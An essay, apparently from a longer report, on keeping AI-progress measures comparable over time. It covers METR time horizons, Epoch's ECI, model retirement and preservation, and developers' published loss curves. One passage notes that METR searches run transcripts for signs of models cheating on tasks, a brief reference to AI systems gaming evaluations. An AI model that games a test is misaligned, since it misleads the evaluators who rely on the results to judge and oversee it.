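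A change of version is easy to confuse with a change of period. The online post *METR Time Horizons* treated version 1.1 as news that progress had become much faster, comparing growth of 10 times a year with the 3.3 times implied by METR's original doubling time of seven months. But the original figure covered the years since 2019, and the old version already had a doubling time of 109 days, or about 10 times a year, for models since 2024. Most of the difference between the two growth rates therefore comes from looking at recent years alone. For models since 2024, the new version shortened the doubling time from 109 to 89 days, which raised growth from about 10 to 17 times a year.

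### When the tasks run out

Version 1.1 soon became too easy as well, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. By March, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, while the longest task took 30 hours and most of the others took far less. For horizons this long, the estimate depends largely on a few long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve. METR's warning about values above 16 hours followed in May.

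To repair the measure, METR published a second version of its time horizons in November 2026, with tasks far longer than the old ones and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days), with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months (64 to 149 days). Both recent estimates from version 1.1, 131 days and 89 days, fall inside this interval, so the new version gives no clear sign that the pace has changed. But the interval is wide, and horizons could be growing by a factor of anywhere from about 5 to 50 a year.

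METR put some of the open-ended work in a separate group because no program can score it. For example, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR staff judged the results. They found none of the designs useful, though the best, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, had moved from clearly below the required standard to borderline above it within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, Newsroom America reports. These judgements have no established link to minutes of human work, so the safest course is to start a new series for them.

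### How well human time measures difficulty

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human task times it is based on. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By METR's analysis, 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than those times, because overestimating a task's length can put it in that group.

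If every estimate of human task time were twice the true value, every measured horizon would also be doubled but the growth rate would stay the same, so the error would matter only to someone interested in the horizons themselves. But if the estimates were right for one-hour tasks and twice the true value for eight-hour tasks, an apparent improvement from one hour to eight would really be from one hour to four, which is two doublings instead of three. One of the lead researchers at METR reports a colleague's concern that such an error could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

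*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This possible bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

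Even a perfectly accurate measure of how long a task takes people may not predict how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results and compared it with the human time. Over the whole range, longer tasks were harder, but between about 2 and 30 minutes the relationship almost disappeared. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

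METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so it misses the stretch where difficulty is flat. Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend, and their version better predicted results on held-out tasks. Some of their horizon estimates for models in the 2-to-15-minute range fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates.

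Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons almost exactly match their estimates of each model's overall ability, once they put both on the same scale. The published trend may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown, even though its axis is misleading between 2 and 30 minutes. Using corrected minutes would make the axis more accurate and the measured growth less even. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have risen exponentially, but they warn that longer tasks may bring another flat or steep stretch, which METR's curve would again miss.

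### Joining tests that no single model has taken

Nguyen and Fithian's method comes from item response theory, which statisticians developed for exams in which different students answer different questions. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The ECI uses the same idea for AI models and benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, its basic equation is:

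> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models of different capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The equation for time horizons is almost the same, with the logarithm of human time in place of *D*.

A small example shows how the equation links benchmarks. For simplicity, α is 1 for each benchmark. Model A has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3.

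| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 20% | not tested |
| Model B | not tested | 50% | 20% |

The zero point is arbitrary, so A's capability can be set to 0. A's 50 percent on benchmark 1 then gives that benchmark a difficulty of 0, and its 20 percent on benchmark 2 gives a difficulty of 1.39. B scored 50 percent on benchmark 2, so its capability is also 1.39. B's 20 percent on benchmark 3 gives a difficulty of 2.77. Benchmarks 1 and 3 are now on one scale, although no model has taken both. The equation predicts that A would score about 6 percent on benchmark 3 and that B would score 80 percent on benchmark 1.

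The example depends on benchmark 2, the shared test. Suppose some of its questions had leaked into A's training data and raised A's score from 10 percent to 20. Without the leak, benchmark 2 would have a difficulty of 2.20, and the estimates for B and benchmark 3 would each be 0.81 higher as well. One bad score on the shared test therefore shifts every estimate beyond it. A single score is less likely to distort the real index this much, because the index has many shared benchmarks. The risk is greatest where few models connect older benchmarks with newer ones.

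The equation gives each model a single capability number, so it assumes that models that are better at one thing are generally better at others. That is roughly true of many benchmarks, but a model trained mainly for mathematics could do better on mathematics tests than its number predicts. If developers begin to specialise, the index could change because of which benchmarks it includes.

A common scale doesn't guarantee that equal steps mean equal progress. Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that benchmark scores may show which model is better but not by how much, because a small step in score can correspond to a large step in real ability. On this view, linking can keep the ranking of models correct from year to year but can't show whether progress is accelerating. The objection is strongest against the ECI, which has no external unit.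 Time horizons do have one, but the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that it can also mislead.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian version of this statistical model. A Bayesian fit starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it as scores come in. An AI model with few scores keeps a wide range and stays closer to the starting assumption. Epoch AI can apply a new fit to all the AI models at once, so the curve needs no join, but a value copied in October may no longer match the current one. An ECI score, like any figure from a live database, therefore needs its vintage, meaning the date of the dataset, beside it. Checking the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 won't show whether other values have changed, because those two scores are fixed.

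### Converting index points into hours

Some forecasters use the ECI to extend the time-horizon chart by fitting a line to models that have both measures, then converting newer models' index scores into hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these converted horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their models perform on real work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

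Part of this gap comes from the conversion. METR trusted its measurements only up to 16 hours, so no reliable overlap between the two measures supports a horizon of 26.7 hours. The 80 percent horizon is also the less stable of METR's two figures.

But much of the gap probably reflects differences between the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while a company's own work depends on background knowledge and is harder to judge. The converted horizons may still be right for METR's kind of task, but the companies' figures show that they shouldn't be read as the length of real research work a model can take over.

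Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated trends predicted, which is a more serious problem for forecasters. If the gap between the two kinds of task were constant, the growth rates would be equal, so the slower growth suggests that the gap is widening, though the data cover only four months at one company.

### Breaks caused by the test itself

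METR can change a time horizon without changing any task or model, because the result also depends on how it runs the test. The software around a model, often called a scaffold, gives it tools, passes on its instructions and manages each step. When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran some models on both the old and new tasks with both programs. For o3, the horizons in minutes were:

| | Vivaria (old software) | Inspect (new software) |
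|---|---|---|
| Version 1 tasks | 94 | 78 |
| Version 1.1 tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new software lowered o3's horizon by 17 percent on the old tasks but barely changed it on the new ones. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, the old software, and METR suggests that these two models were sensitive to their instructions and tools. If METR had changed the tasks and the software together and published only 94 and 119, outside readers could not have separated the two effects. Testing all four combinations takes more runs, but it shows that the tasks caused most of the change.

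Results also depend on the inference budget, which is how much a model may write and compute while working on a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute had seven models carry out simulated cyberattacks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of the gains levelling off. With the limit fixed at 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a company network, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

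The second comparison shows progress in the models because the token budget stayed the same. If the institute had given GPT-4o 10 million tokens and the newer model 100 million, the rise would have reflected both a better model and a larger budget. But a fixed budget of 10 million tokens may be plenty for a short task and far too little for one that takes a person a week. A maintainer can handle both problems by testing each model at two or three fixed budgets and publishing a separate series for each budget.

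A change in the statistical fit can also cause a break. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For strong models, whose 50 percent point lies near the longest available tasks, the flatter curve reached 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones.

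The usual curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. It assumes that strong models succeed almost every time on very easy tasks, but they occasionally fail, and these failures flatten the curve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

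The maintainer can apply a corrected fit to the whole series without new testing, as long as the original results are still available. Nguyen and Fithian could test a different curve because METR has published its data and analysis code. For models that nobody can run any more, such a correction is possible only with the stored results.

### Checks that reveal a bad link

An average can hide a bad link, so a maintainer should look at every case measured both ways. For the seven models in the table above, the average ratio between versions 1 and 1.1 is about 0.96, as if almost nothing had changed. But the individual ratios run from 0.42 to 1.55, and the low ones all belong to the oldest models. Plotting each ratio against the model's release date or score would show the problem. If the ratios rise or fall steadily, multiplying the old series by their average will leave a false change in growth.

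Another check is to hide some of the overlap and try to predict it. METR removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the removed family. Removing single tasks would have been too easy a test, because similar tasks would have remained in the data used to fit the curve. The best predictions came from a version in which every AI shares the same β. Nguyen and Fithian started from that version and improved on it by letting the curve bend. The same test works for an index such as the ECI, by hiding some known benchmark scores and comparing them with the predictions.

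A link should also hold when a few cases are removed. METR recalculated its time horizons without the tasks it had published, because models might have trained on them. Most 50 percent horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, from about 12 hours to a little over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from one small group of machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Whatever caused the drop, a horizon that depends this much on a few tasks makes a link unreliable.

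Repeated attempts can make the overlap look larger than it is. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of cases, a model either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every one, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent. An analyst therefore learns much less from eight attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of eight tasks, so a maintainer should judge an overlap by its number of distinct tasks.

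Publishing the trends for the old version, the new version and the linked series also lets readers check whether a claim about faster progress depends on the version or the starting date. METR's doubling times for the three, 165, 131 and 196 days, look inconsistent unless the reader knows that the first two trends start in 2023 and the third in 2019.

If the ratios vary widely and the maintainer can't measure more cases both ways, the two versions should stay separate. A chart can show them as two lines, with a visible gap at the break and a growth rate calculated for each.

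## Keeping old models, tests and data for remeasurement

Researchers can link two versions of a measure only if they can still measure some of the old cases. METR left some models out of version 1.1 of its time horizons because they were no longer available. It ran two others, o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4, on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models. Without those runs, the new version would probably lack one of its two oldest points.

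### How long models stay available

Outside testers send requests to a closed model through the developer's API, and those requests fail once the developer retires the model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each lasted roughly 12 to 14 months. METR has published a new version of its time horizons about every ten months, in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. A Claude model released soon after one version will therefore usually still be available for the next, but not for the one after that.

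The table lists some models that hold a long-run measure together. The dates for GPT-5 and o3 come from OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns.

| Model | Use in a long-run measure | Developer's API access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fixed at 130 on the ECI | 28 October 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Links time-horizon versions 1 and 1.1 | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Links time-horizon versions 1 and 1.1 | 15 June 2026 |
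| o3 | Links time-horizon versions 1 and 1.1 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Fixed at 150 on the ECI, and links versions 1 and 1.1 | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Links time-horizon versions 1 and 1.1 | 22 January 2027 |

After 11 December, outsiders will have no ordinary access to either of the two models that fix the ECI's scale. Epoch AI can keep them at 130 and 150 because it has their old scores. But a benchmark written in 2027 can be linked to them only through other models that have been run on both old and new tests.

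Some Claude models may stay available longer through Amazon and Google, which set their own retirement dates for the models they host. Access can also end without the usual notice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026. The model is available again, but a tester halfway through a set of runs would have had to stop.

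### What to keep and who has it

A time horizon depends on six things that a maintainer would need in order to measure it again.

| What to keep | What it allows later | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as API access or weights (its parameters) | Running old models on new tasks | The developer, or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model |
| The exact version and the date of the test | Matching a score to the right model | The developer, and testers who recorded it |
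| The tasks, including removed and corrected ones | Running new models on the old test | METR, which keeps most of them private |
| The times human experts took | Checking the conversion into minutes | METR |
| Prompts, settings and scaffold | Separating a change in the model from a change in the test | The tester, or the developer if the scaffold is a product such as Claude Code |
| Full logs of each run | Scoring old runs by new rules | The tester |

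A model's version is easy to neglect because several versions can share a name. In METR's original estimates, one 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon over 50 percent longer than the other. A model can also change between testing and release. METR (2026) based its September observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on a snapshot that it later called "Model 3 Early", and Anthropic released the model in November. If Anthropic changed the model in between, those observations apply to a slightly different model from the one customers use.

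Developers can also stop accepting old settings for a model that is still available. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is, and testers often set it low to make results more repeatable. Anthropic's newest API version rejects temperature and two related settings for every model, and older API versions reject non-default values for Claude Opus 4.7 and later. So a tester who used a temperature of zero on an old Claude model can't do the same on a new one.

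Researchers should keep copies of their prompts and results outside the developer's systems. OpenAI scheduled its hosted testing tool and its store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026, and advised customers to move their prompts into their own code.

Logs cost the least to keep and have already been useful. For example, Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's published results without any new runs. Complete transcripts allow more kinds of analysis than a list of successes and failures. METR searches its runs for signs of cheating, and if it later finds a new kind, it can search the old transcripts for it. But logs don't show how an old model would have done on a task it never attempted.

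Other measures require fewer materials, though some are harder to get. The ECI doesn't require data on how long tasks take people. Remeasuring OpenAI's pretraining loss series requires the pretrained models and the test text, which OpenAI holds. Databases of training compute require dated copies and the inputs behind each estimate.

### What developers promise about retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Under its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the company will also interview each model before retirement and write a report on the model's use. It lists lost research among the downsides of retiring models and hopes to make old ones available again, but it doesn't promise researchers access.

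The promise therefore keeps remeasurement possible but doesn't provide it. It doesn't clearly cover the model before reinforcement learning, which a pretraining loss series needs, because that version is normally not released as a product. The promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic does, and it doesn't cover the software needed to run the weights.

Claude Opus 3 is the exception so far. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it intends to grant API access requests liberally, but it does not commit to doing the same for other models. API access is what makes the model useful for measurement, since testers need to send thousands of automated requests.

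OpenAI's policy on retiring models sets notice periods but doesn't promise to keep the weights. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. GPT-5 and o3 got six months' notice, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and OpenAI gave no reason in the notice. After a shutdown, some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model.

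### Costs, security and cheaper options

Anthropic retires models mainly because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. The cost rises this way when models must be available to customers at any hour, but remeasurement needs far less availability. METR launches about a thousand runs per model, which in theory take around a day. If a developer opened each retired model to testers for two weeks a year, the hardware for one model could run 26 models of similar size in turn. Anthropic has retired 20 model versions since November 2024. Engineering time may be the larger cost, because engineers have to keep old models working as chips and software change.

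Security concerns are strongest when a developer hands over a model's weights. If the developer published them, anyone could run the model indefinitely, but the developer could never take the weights back, and everyone would learn the parameter count. Giving a copy to an outside archive would add another place it could be stolen from. Briefly reopening the API avoids both problems. It also adds little risk of misuse, since an old model is usually weaker than those already on sale, though its safeguards may be out of date. Testers also face a security risk, because each run sends their private tasks to someone else's servers.

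The maintainer of a test can write more tasks than the current version needs and keep the extra ones private. When a developer announces that it will retire a model, the maintainer runs the model on these reserve tasks and stores the results. If some of the tasks later enter a new version of the test, the old model already has results on them.

The reserved tasks have to suit the departing model. An eight-hour task gives almost no information about a model with a four-minute horizon, because the model will fail it. The most useful tasks are those the model completes about half the time. These will be too easy for models two years later, so a long series needs a chain in which each generation of models is tested on some of the same tasks as the next. Errors build up along the chain. If each link is uncertain by 10 percent and the errors are independent, four links together are uncertain by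 about 21 percent.

The time available for measurement can also be short. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with its reasoning visible, for only ten business days before release, while a full time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which leaves more time for remeasurement, provided the reserve is ready when the notice comes.

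The test software needs the same care. METR ran the two departing models on the new tasks with its old software, Vivaria. Nobody can check how a software change affects a model that is no longer available, but METR checked three that still were and found little difference. On the new tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes with the old software and 5 with the new, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57.

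Open-weight models are another cheap option, because anyone who saves the files can run them on any future test. METR has already measured several, including DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. A few of these could serve as permanent reference models that must be run on every new version of a test. Their scores would show how the new test differs from the old one across the range they cover. They usually trail the best closed models, though, so they can't be used to compare the tests at the top of the scale.

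### Shared records that closed

Results can also disappear when the website that collects them closes. Papers with Code, launched in 2018, linked machine-learning papers to their code and let authors and other users submit benchmark results. It hosted 1,500 leaderboards covering more than a thousand tasks, according to Coursera. Meta, which had bought the site, closed it in July 2025.

Accounts differ on what survived the shutdown of Papers with Code. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) describes the loss of historical benchmark tables, task leaderboards and links between papers and independent code as not fully recoverable. Coursera reports that the data remain public, and *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, by the self-described successor CodeSOTA, points to archived snapshots on GitHub. The loss is probably smaller than the 2026 paper suggests,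 because researchers can still look up old results in the snapshots, and Papers with Code's open licence allowed others to copy and reuse its contents. However, new results are no longer steadily added in one place.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said it would continue the work, but it requires models to be publicly available on its platform, whereas Papers with Code accepted results from anywhere. This rule creates a break in coverage for a measure of frontier progress because it excludes the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Niels, who works on open-source projects at Hugging Face, has also been rebuilding the leaderboards with AI agents that read papers, and was checking the results alone.

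Rebuilding a record from papers introduces errors that the original submissions might have avoided. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which does this for one field, warns that it may merge results from different test procedures into one ranking, and that even people struggle to tell which results are compatible. It also shows that a shared record is useful, because researchers often compare a new method with a weak version of an older, simpler one. On the Cornell dataset, the best known result for a simple type of neural network beat every other kind of method in 57 percent of the papers that used the dataset.

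Some benchmark series end even though the benchmark is still available. Understanding AI reports that companies have stopped publishing scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, presumably because the scores had stopped rising. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Errors in about 6.5 percent of the questions keep legitimate scores below roughly 93 percent. New scores would add little, but the old ones still provide the early data for longer series.

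Those old scores would be more useful if testers had kept every answer, because they could then drop the faulty questions and recalculate. With only the total, GPT-4's score on the sound questions could be anywhere from about 85 to 92 percent, depending on how many of its answers to the faulty questions were marked right.

### Vintages and the AI Index

Even when a database stays open, its past values can change from one version to the next. Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives two counts of the notable AI models released in 2025. The downloadable chapter, which uses the February version of Epoch AI's database, lists 50 from the United States and 30 from China. By November, Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gave 59 and 35.

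A later vintage is the likely reason, but the web page gives neither a date nor an explanation. A later vintage also can't account for every difference. The chapter compares the water used to run GPT-4o in a year with the drinking water needs of 12 million people, while the web page gives 1.2 million, which looks like a corrected error.

The comparison between the countries barely changes. The United States had 1.67 times as many models as China in the chapter and 1.69 times as many on the web page. The trend over time is less certain. Stanford HAI reports that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024 (95 against 98 in its charts). The web page lists 14 more models than the chapter for those two countries alone, which would turn that fall into a rise if the 2024 count stayed the same.

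The latest year in a database of AI models will usually look too low, because compilers have had less time to find its models. It would be fairer to compare the 2025 count as of February 2026 with the 2024 count as of February 2025, so that compilers had the same amount of time to find each year's models. That requires a copy of the database from February 2025. Saving a copy on a fixed date each year takes almost no effort, and a dated list of changes, like the one METR keeps beside its time horizons, helps to explain why two copies differ.

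## Using figures that only developers can produce

Dated copies protect databases that outsiders can compile, but some of the newest measures of AI progress depend on data that only a developer has, such as a model's loss before reinforcement learning or the share of a company's research done by its AI. Outsiders cannot repeat these measurements, so before adopting one as a series, a maintainer has to work out what the figure counts and what besides progress could change it.

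### How to read OpenAI's loss curve

Log-perplexity, the same quantity as pretraining loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. Raschka (2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

Suppose the sentence is "I really like dark chocolate" and only the last two tokens count. One model gives "dark" a probability of 0.2 and then, having seen "dark", gives "chocolate" 0.8. The negative logarithms are 1.61 and 0.22, and the log-perplexity is their average, 0.92. A better model gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.9, so its negative logarithms are 1.39 and 0.11 and its log-perplexity is 0.75.

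These averages are easier to understand as typical probabilities. A log-perplexity of 0.92 corresponds to a probability of 40 percent, which is the geometric mean of 20 and 80 percent. A log-perplexity of 0.75 corresponds to 47 percent.

OpenAI's real values cover a similar range. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these values, the models typically give the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability would be about 50 percent.

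These steps look tiny next to the abilities that came with them, partly because code is full of brackets and repeated names that even a weak model predicts, so most of the progress probably happens at the few tokens that depend on understanding the program. The average doesn't show which tokens improved. It also doesn't show which abilities will appear at which value, and Pachocki counts this distance from practical tests among the measure's weaknesses.

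The expectations also hold only for one text, which OpenAI took from its own codebase. overfeed.news describes it as the "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that OpenAI could replace it. If it did so during a long series, all the values would change, and 0.70 would no longer mean what it means today.

In METR's fit, described earlier, the curve fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, it falls by 0.117 in nine months, more than the whole drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The same fall would take more than five years at the earlier rate. Cotra and colleagues left OpenAI's newest model, which is still internal, out of the fit.

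The factor of seven depends on where the fitted lines meet and how they bend. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The range is wide because the steeper line covers less than a year of models.

### Why the curve bends

The simplest reason to doubt the bend in OpenAI's curve is a change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokeniser, and GPT-4o used a newer one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, relays a concern that the curve may not correct for the switch.

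Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Suppose the new tokeniser cuts the test text into 5 percent fewer tokens. A model as good as GPT-4 would have the same total loss, but its average would be 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's reported value of about 0.904 would then be an improvement of roughly 0.05, whereas the chart shows less than 0.01.

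This effect would make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were and make the factor of seven too large. It couldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again. OpenAI could remove the doubt by dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

The test text is another possible cause. OpenAI acknowledges that it is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but accepts that it's possible.

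A small test text is less of a problem here than a small sample is in a survey, because every model predicts the same tokens, so an unusually hard passage raises all the values together. The greater danger is that newer models may have trained on more material that resembles the test. Raschka expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to include in the training mix. A model that trained on more code would predict OpenAI's codebase better even if it were no better at predicting anything else.

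The bend may also be real but temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its co-founder Greg Brockman then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had built up and then caught up in scale over the next five or six months.

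gw doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the long flat stretch as well as the steep fall, since the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss across almost three years. If gw is right, the slope after February 2026 measures a backlog, and extending it into 2027 would overstate progress.

The speed-up could also be real and lasting, for example because AI now does more of the research. The loss curve alone isn't enough to tell a lasting speed-up from a backlog, because the two look the same until the backlog runs out.

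Cotra and colleagues call for more data to help interpret the curve. Raschka would like to see the same values plotted against training compute. The table lists the data that would test each explanation.

| Explanation | What it would mean for the curve | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A new tokeniser | The years before 2026 were steeper than they look | Loss per character for all 13 models |
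| Test text too small or too close to the training data | Some of the bend is not general progress | The size of the text, and the same models' loss on a second text, such as ordinary prose |
| A backlog of research and scale | The bend is real, but the slope will fall back | Loss plotted against training compute, and values for the next few models |
| A lasting speed-up | The bend is real and the slope will hold | The same compute plot, and another year of values |

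OpenAI could quickly supply the figures for the first two rows if it has kept its old models as they were before reinforcement learning. Filling in the last two rows would take time as well as disclosure.

METR sees no matching break at the start of 2026 in two capability indices, the ECI and its own Capability Index, although a model that predicts text much better should also score better on tests. In a research note of 5 December, reported by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A model that reasons through a problem at length can score higher even if it is no better at predicting the next token.

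OpenAI's progress may therefore have come first from better use of long answers and later from better prediction, with the index rising steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. If it is right, an index can rise steadily while the source of progress changes greatly, and the loss curve can bend without any change in the overall pace.

### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's objections

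Kaplan's reply of 4 December gave outsiders a second curve to compare with OpenAI's. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report, the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models dated August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier models and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on general capability.

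Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. Anthropic's curve weakens the case that the speed-up is an artefact, because a fault in OpenAI's test text couldn't affect Anthropic's own measurement. It also gives some support to gw, since OpenAI, which had fallen behind on pretraining, has the sharper bend.

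Kaplan values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The main objection is that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compares loss with AECI, a capability index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both the AECI and the ECI. The values below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
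|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models gained ten points on the index while their loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but ranks third on the index, behind o1 and o3.

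Loss alone is a poor measure of general progress, but a loss series can still be useful if its maintainer publishes and interprets it alongside a capability index. If loss fell while the index stayed flat, or the index rose while loss stayed flat, the difference would show which stage of training had changed.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can move the figure by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a developer building a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinite.

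That trick would be easy to spot, but subtler versions might be hard to classify. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains its models to predict several tokens at once, or adopts an unusual tokeniser. Either choice could shift the loss, even if the company made it for honest reasons.

A developer's incentive to shift a figure depends on how people use it. A developer that publishes loss to show progress would like the number to be low, but under a limit of the kind Pachocki proposes, it would like the number to look high. The bias in a series could therefore change partway through if the series begins as voluntary disclosure and later becomes the basis of a limit. A maintainer should mark the date when the use changed, as well as any change of method.

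The third objection is that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous, according to oaoage's summary. This objection applies more to limits than to measurement.

The curves also can't show which company is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan thinks only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

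Even comparing the slopes of two companies' loss curves can mislead. Suppose half of one company's test text is routine code that every model predicts almost perfectly, while the other company's text has none. If the loss on difficult code falls from 1.0 to 0.8 at both companies, the first curve falls by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, although the models improved equally. The date when a curve bends is safer to compare than its steepness.

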